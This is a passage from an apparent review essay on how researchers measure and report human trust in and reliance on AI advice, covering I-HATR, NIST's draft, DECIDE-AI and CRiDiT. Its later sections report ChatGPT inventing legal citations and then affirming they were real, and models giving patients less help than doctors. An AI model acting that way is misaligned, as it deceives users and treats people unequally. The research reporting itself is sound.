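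Baltes and colleagues object that a programmer may accept code because of a deadline, and that many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Accepted code can also contain security flaws, so a high acceptance rate may be undesirable. Researchers in human-computer interaction and information systems more often build on established models and separate appropriate from inappropriate trust. The disagreement about whether accepting advice amounts to trust is thus partly between disciplines.

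### Were there two eras?

The healthcare review divides the history into an automation era, when researchers concentrated on reliability and predictability and asked whether a system could be trusted, and an AI era, when they turned to appropriate reliance and asked how people should rely on a system.

The review calls the automation era "system-centered" and cites Lee and See in support. But their paper is subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance" and is mainly about misuse and disuse. The review also contradicts itself by dating the study of trust in automation from Muir's 1987 paper and describing her model as a way to calibrate users' reliance on decision aids. Mehrotra and colleagues, in their 2024 review, describe her purpose in nearly the same way, but write of calibrating trust. On either description, calibration was a concern from the start, though it supposedly became one only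 with AI.

The review's selection rule may have contributed to the mistake. Its examples of an "AI-era element" include reliance and disuse, but "disuse" was already in the title of Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper. If reviewers count these ideas as AI-era elements, they will naturally find that AI researchers care about them.

The review overstates how little attention automation researchers paid to differences between people. Their samples were often too small to study such differences well, but John Lee's model gave each operator a personal bias towards automatic or manual control. Hoff and Bashir, whom the review cites when it calls the period "mechanistic", made a person's lasting tendency to trust automation one of their three layers of trust.

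The description of the AI era is also too neat, because it overlooks two groups of researchers who weren't studying appropriate reliance. Those 23 prominent papers on technology acceptance examined what makes people adopt AI, and many medical researchers were trying to raise trust whether or not the system deserved it.

Part of the story still holds. Mehrotra and colleagues found that publications on appropriate trust and related terms increased sharply in the decade to 2022. Many more people therefore work on the problem now, but it may not take up a larger share of the field, because research on trust was growing anyway. The technology also changed, which raised questions about explanations and about models that learn.

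Measurement also changed. Muir, Moray and John Lee mainly studied how trust and use varied with a machine's faults. Recent experimenters can more often check each decision against the right answer, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, because an AI that gives advice produces a series of separate answers. This is a real advance in studying appropriate reliance, but Muir had already raised the question in 1987. The label "system-centered" fits some AI research better than Muir's, especially the many tests of calibration error and faithfulness that involve no users.

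## Proposals to report both kinds of evidence

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* is unreliable as history, but it contains an unusually explicit proposal for joint reporting, which means publishing system-side and human-side measures for the same system, task and cases. Under its framework, Interdisciplinary Human-AI Trust Research (I-HATR), researchers report two "evidence chains" from a single experiment, one on whether people can trust the system and one on how far they do trust it, and why.

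### What I-HATR requires

The review's minimum list comes to this:

| The system | The user | The task |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Trust, on a validated scale | Risk |
| Faithfulness and stability of explanations | Rates of over- and under-reliance | Time pressure |
| Robustness | Cognitive load | |

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for nearly identical cases. Robustness is how well the system works despite likely disturbances, such as a blurred scan. Cognitive load is mental effort, which researchers can measure with a short questionnaire or a bodily signal.

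The task column helps readers interpret the other two. A nurse who accepts 95% of a program's advice may trust it too much, or may have only ten seconds per patient and no chance to do anything else. The review also recommends reporting who is accountable for the decision, which version of the model people used, and how precise the results are.

Accuracy isn't on the list, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention. To measure over-reliance, researchers already need to know which answers were right, so they could report accuracy without extra work. Resolution is also missing, which is more serious because a low calibration error means little without it.

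The review proposes the framework but reports no experiment testing it. It is a narrative review, with no formal assessment of bias in the included studies. The reviewers sorted the measures in those studies into system-side and human-side groups and derived the list from these groups. They call this mapping conceptual and describe it as "design scaffolding rather than a prescriptive checklist". They do not claim that each measure on one side has a counterpart on the other.

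### Two assistants with the same calibration error

An invented example shows what joint reporting can add. A hospital tests two assistants by asking them whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. The assistants give identical answers, 80 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they display.

Assistant A displays 75% every time, so it is always 5 points underconfident. Assistant B displays 95% for 60 of the X-rays and gets 54 of those right (90%). It displays 60% for the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). B is therefore 5 points overconfident on the first group and 5 points underconfident on the second. Both assistants have an expected calibration error of 0.05.

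One doctor works with A and another with B. Each reads an X-ray, sees the assistant's advice and then decides. Suppose both doctors give the same first answers, 70 of them right. Each disagrees with the assistant on 40 X-rays, and the assistant is right on 25 of these and the doctor on 15.

A's doctor has no basis for choosing between her answer and A's, so she adopts A's in 20 of the 40 disagreements, more or less at random. B's doctor adopts B's answer in the 20 disagreements where it displays 95%, and B is right in 17 of them. He keeps his own answer in the 20 where B displays 60%, and he is right in 12.

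| | Assistant's accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution term | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Doctor's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 76% |
| B | 80% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 84% |

A buyer who saw only the accuracy and the calibration error would think the assistants equally good and might choose the cheaper one. If that was A, the doctor using it would make more mistakes than A does alone.

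The reliance scores alone would show that B's doctor did better, but not why. The resolution term suggests that training A's doctor would achieve little, because A displays the same figure for every X-ray. Without that term, the hospital might decide that the doctor needed training. A report that followed I-HATR's list exactly would include the difference in reliance but omit its likely cause.

Averages would hide the difference between the two doctors. Each agreed with their assistant from the start on 60 X-rays and adopted its answer on 20 more, so each doctor's final answers matched the assistant's 80% of the time. The assistants were also right 80% of the time. Anyone comparing those two figures would conclude that both doctors relied on their assistant exactly as much as they should.

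The best protection against incomplete reporting is to publish a record of each case, with the person's first answer, the advice, the displayed confidence, the final answer and the correct answer. Other researchers can then calculate whatever the original team left out. Where patient privacy prevents this, a count of each combination of these values would be almost as useful.

### NIST's draft and a maturity score

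*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) is a draft written for the US standards agency, NIST, about how users come to trust an AI system. Stanton and Jensen separated a system's technical trustworthiness from the user's trust, and proposed an equation for the user's trust. The equation combines user trust potential, which covers a person's general readiness to trust AI, with perceived system trustworthiness, which covers the experience of using the system and the user's opinion of its technical qualities.

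ANSI (2021) listed the nine qualities in the draft: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each quality, the equation includes how much it matters to the user for the task and whether the user thinks the system has enough of it. In an example from VentureBeat (2021), 90% accuracy may be enough for choosing music but not for diagnosing cancer.

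Measured accuracy enters NIST's equation only through the user's opinion of it. The equation can therefore explain how two people can read the same test results and trust the system differently, but it cannot show whether their trust is well founded. NIST described the equation as an illustration of the factors involved, and the draft is mainly a research agenda, with tables of questions for researchers to answer.

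In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) focused on evaluating the system. Most of them work at Sandia, a US national security laboratory. In their model, an expert scores a system from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, always for a particular task. Developers can use the scores to inform users, set targets with a customer, or identify where methods are missing.

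The scores measure how much is known about a system, not how good it is. If careful tests establish that a model fails half the time, it can still score highly for performance. A system also has to meet every requirement of a level to reach it. Steinmetz and colleagues scored two examples:

| | ChatGPT with GPT-4, for questions about nuclear science | PhaseNet, for detecting earthquake waves in Italy |
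|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on general science benchmarks, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science, so its performance score could not exceed 2. PhaseNet, a specialist neural network, scored higher because researchers had tested it on the task itself and estimated the uncertainty of the results. Its recall, the share of real wave arrivals it finds, was 0.80 ± 0.05.

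The model requires evidence about users only at its higher levels. Developers must test the interface to reach level 3 for usability, but they don't have to measure how well users do their own work with the system until level 4 for performance, which Steinmetz and colleagues call aspirational for most systems. No level requires a trust rating or a reliance score. The model is therefore a way to report evidence about the system to users, in the hope that they will adjust their trust. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test whether users do so, and they acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective.

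### A precedent from medicine

Medical researchers already have a numbered checklist, DECIDE-AI, that covers both the system and the people using it. Vasey and colleagues developed it for reports on early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions, when doctors first use a system with real patients. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in its consensus process.

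The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and researchers note the page where they address each one. Under intended use, for example, they describe the medical problem, current practice, the patients, the people who will use the system and how it will fit into their work.

Other guidelines cover the later stages. SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's plan and CONSORT-AI covers its results, including how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what went wrong in cases with errors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* concludes from these guidelines that researchers should record from the start how clinicians check, override or act on a model's recommendations, without waiting until they have established the model's accuracy.

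Unlike I-HATR, DECIDE-AI covers only one stage of clinical research. Its purpose is to show whether a system is ready for a bigger trial, not to provide a general method for studying trust. But the users in the studies it covers are clinicians working with patients, so they have something at stake, which most participants in trust experiments do not.

### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

Like Lee and See, the healthcare review illustrates trust calibration with a chart whose diagonal marks calibrated trust. The horizontal axis shows actual trustworthiness and the vertical axis shows perceived trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1.

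The review's graph shows the idea clearly but is hard to use for measurement, because a trust rating and an error rate have no common unit. The horizontal axis combines a system's competence with its governance, and the vertical axis combines users' beliefs with their reliance. The review gives no rule for turning either combination into a number.

Suppose both doctors in the invented example rate their trust at 5.8 on the 1-to-7 scale, which is 0.80 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If trustworthiness means the assistant's accuracy, which is also 0.80, the rating is exactly on the diagonal. If it means 1 minus the calibration error, which is 0.95, the same rating shows that the doctors trust too little. If it means accuracy on B's harder group of X-rays, which is 0.65, the same rating shows that B's doctor trusts too much.

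Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that performs this kind of subtraction while people use it. At each step, the program calculates

$$\Delta_t=H_t-M_t$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust and $M_t$ an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the program reports too much or too little trust and tries to correct it. Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 recorded steps.

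Every session began with a report of too little trust, before anyone had asked the chatbot anything. The starting value of $M$ was 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The starting value of $H$ came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. A participant who gave an average answer of 5 out of 7, which most people would call fairly trusting, would start at 0.67. To avoid the report, participants would have needed an average above 6. (The questionnaire also counted worries about privacy as a sign of trust, because the researchers had not reversed those questions.)

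This matters because the program responds to low trust by telling users that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. It would tell lawyers this based on a general benchmark, regardless of how well the chatbot had done on legal work.

Other results also depended on how Ding and colleagues had set up the two estimates:

- The program had its strictest threshold for legal tasks, where the risk was greatest, but it reported a mismatch least often there (64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance). The gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller.
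- A hidden observer planted faults and lowered $M$ before the participant had seen the faulty answer. Even a perfectly attentive person would therefore seem to trust too much for one step.
- When the program reported too much trust, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases. But the observer counted a correction as evidence in the system's favour, so $M$ was bound to rise.

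Ding and colleagues acknowledge these problems, writing that nobody has independently established that the two numbers are comparable. They want to replace the difference between them with a criterion that keeps the evidence behind each estimate. They also suggest tasks in which people choose between options of known quality, so that a bad choice is clearly the person's error.

Subtraction is justified when both numbers measure the same quantity, such as how many of 100 X-rays a doctor expects the assistant to get right and how many it does get right. Guo and colleagues' losses are also a fair comparison because they compare the accuracy of two sets of decisions. An attitude such as trust has no equivalent among error rates, so it is best to report the rating next to them without subtracting.

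### Does this user have good grounds?

A person can rely on a correct answer for a bad reason. If a doctor accepts a correct diagnosis because it is fluently written, a reliance score counts this as a success, just as it would if she had checked the evidence.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore propose a third way of evaluating reliance on AI, alongside the two that researchers already use:

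| What researchers evaluate | Question |
|---|---|
| The user's behaviour | Do people rely on the output when it is right? |
| The system and its output | Does it meet standards of performance and governance? |
| The relation between a user and an output | Does this user have adequate grounds for relying on this output? |

The question in the last row resembles Jacovi and Miller's question about warranted trust, but it concerns a single output. Karnatak and colleagues set three conditions for a good answer. The system must communicate the limits of its knowledge (epistemic humility). Users must be able to inspect and challenge the basis of an output (epistemic access). The system must also not discount what people know because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice).

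They illustrate humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. A calibration test that used only first answers would miss this second failure.

For access, they use a study by Magesh and colleagues of legal research tools that link their answers to sources. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained invented sources or real ones that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist, but must read a real one closely to see whether it supports the claim.

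Their example for the last condition is IatroBench, a medical benchmark in which five models gave fuller help when the same question seemed to come from a doctor rather than a patient. A psychiatrist got detailed guidance on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem got a general recommendation to see a professional.

Karnatak and colleagues argue that scores on different conditions should not be averaged, because strength on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a system with invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would average 0.67 despite failing one condition badly. This is also a good reason to keep the rows of a joint report separate.

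The last condition less clearly belongs in the definition. The psychiatrist seems to have good grounds for relying on her detailed answer even though the model treats patients worse. That treatment is unfair and may do harm, but it looks like a separate fault from giving her poor grounds.

The framework sets out principles but no measuring instrument, and Karnatak and colleagues leave each evaluator to decide what counts as adequate. Still, some of it is testable. They write that a legal tool would meet the standard for access if its sources consistently supported its important claims, if typical lawyers could verify this in the time they actually have, and if there was an effective way to correct mistakes. Researchers could add the lawyers' success rate at verification to a joint report as another human-side measure.

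Such a measure needs real users, because a count of refusals does not show how people understand them. An early version of an assistant for development policy could draw on about 50 reports. It declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions, and users took this as a sign that it was weak. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the assistant declined fewer than 10%, and people could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

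### Slow studies, changing models and long lists

A practical objection to joint reporting is that the two kinds of evidence take very different amounts of time to collect. In the invented example, one doctor per assistant is far too few. The difference in relative AI reliance, 0.52 against 0.68, is based on 25 X-rays for each assistant and has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance. With ten doctors per assistant, the standard error would fall to about 0.04 if their judgements were independent. At two minutes per X-ray, those twenty doctors would need 67 hours in total, while a computer can recalculate the calibration error in minutes.

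The developer may replace the model before the doctors have finished. The healthcare review acknowledges that findings about one release may not hold for the next, but it also recommends following real users for 12 to 24 months, which is longer than many releases last.

However, researchers don't need to repeat everything for each new version. They can rerun the system-side tests each time on the same cases. If accuracy, confidence and the screen have hardly changed, the earlier results on reliance are still a reasonable guide. If the new version displays 95% far more often, or presents its explanations in a different style, they need to test new participants. Part of what a user study measures, such as what doctors do when they see 95%, depends on people, who change more slowly than models. But this is only a working assumption, because users' habits change with experience too.

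Small early studies can also help, and DECIDE-AI is meant to make them informative. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that usability tests don't need many participants. A few are enough to find a confusing label, but estimating how often people accept wrong advice takes more.

Longer lists of measures also create more opportunities to report selectively. If a team compares two equally good designs on eight unrelated measures, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is about one in three. The team could put that result in the summary and barely mention the other seven. It could also choose whichever trust scale or reliance score gives the better result.

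Researchers can better address this by naming their main outcome and registering their analysis before they collect data. Shorter lists would not solve it, because a team that reports a single measure may have tried several. The healthcare review recommends registering high-stakes clinical studies and publishing null results. A fixed, numbered list also helps, because readers notice when an item is left blank. I-HATR lacks some of this advantage because it is not a checklist. One version of its minimum also includes robustness, while another includes uncertainty instead, so two teams could report different things and both claim to follow it.

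### Who has taken them up

NIST withdrew its draft on 4 January 2023. The notice gives no reason, and the agency keeps the document for historical purposes only.

The evidence for the maturity model comes mostly from its creators. Steinmetz and colleagues write that they have found it very useful in conversations about trustworthiness. Ding and colleagues cite it as a conceptual framework, but object that it does not specify an initial estimate of trustworthiness for a running system. I-HATR appeared in October 2025, and there is little sign so far that experimenters have followed it.

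DECIDE-AI has the best record of use. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of six studies selected from 5,987 search results, used it to judge the studies' quality. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scored studies of AI for glaucoma by how many DECIDE-AI items they reported. Such scoring is possible only because the items are numbered and fixed, and it gives researchers a reason to report items they might otherwise leave out.

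Even so, a checklist does not guarantee good reports. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology* concluded in 2024 that most clinical AI studies of the previous decade had not properly followed the reporting guidelines for AI. DECIDE-AI was published in 2022, too late for many of those studies to use.
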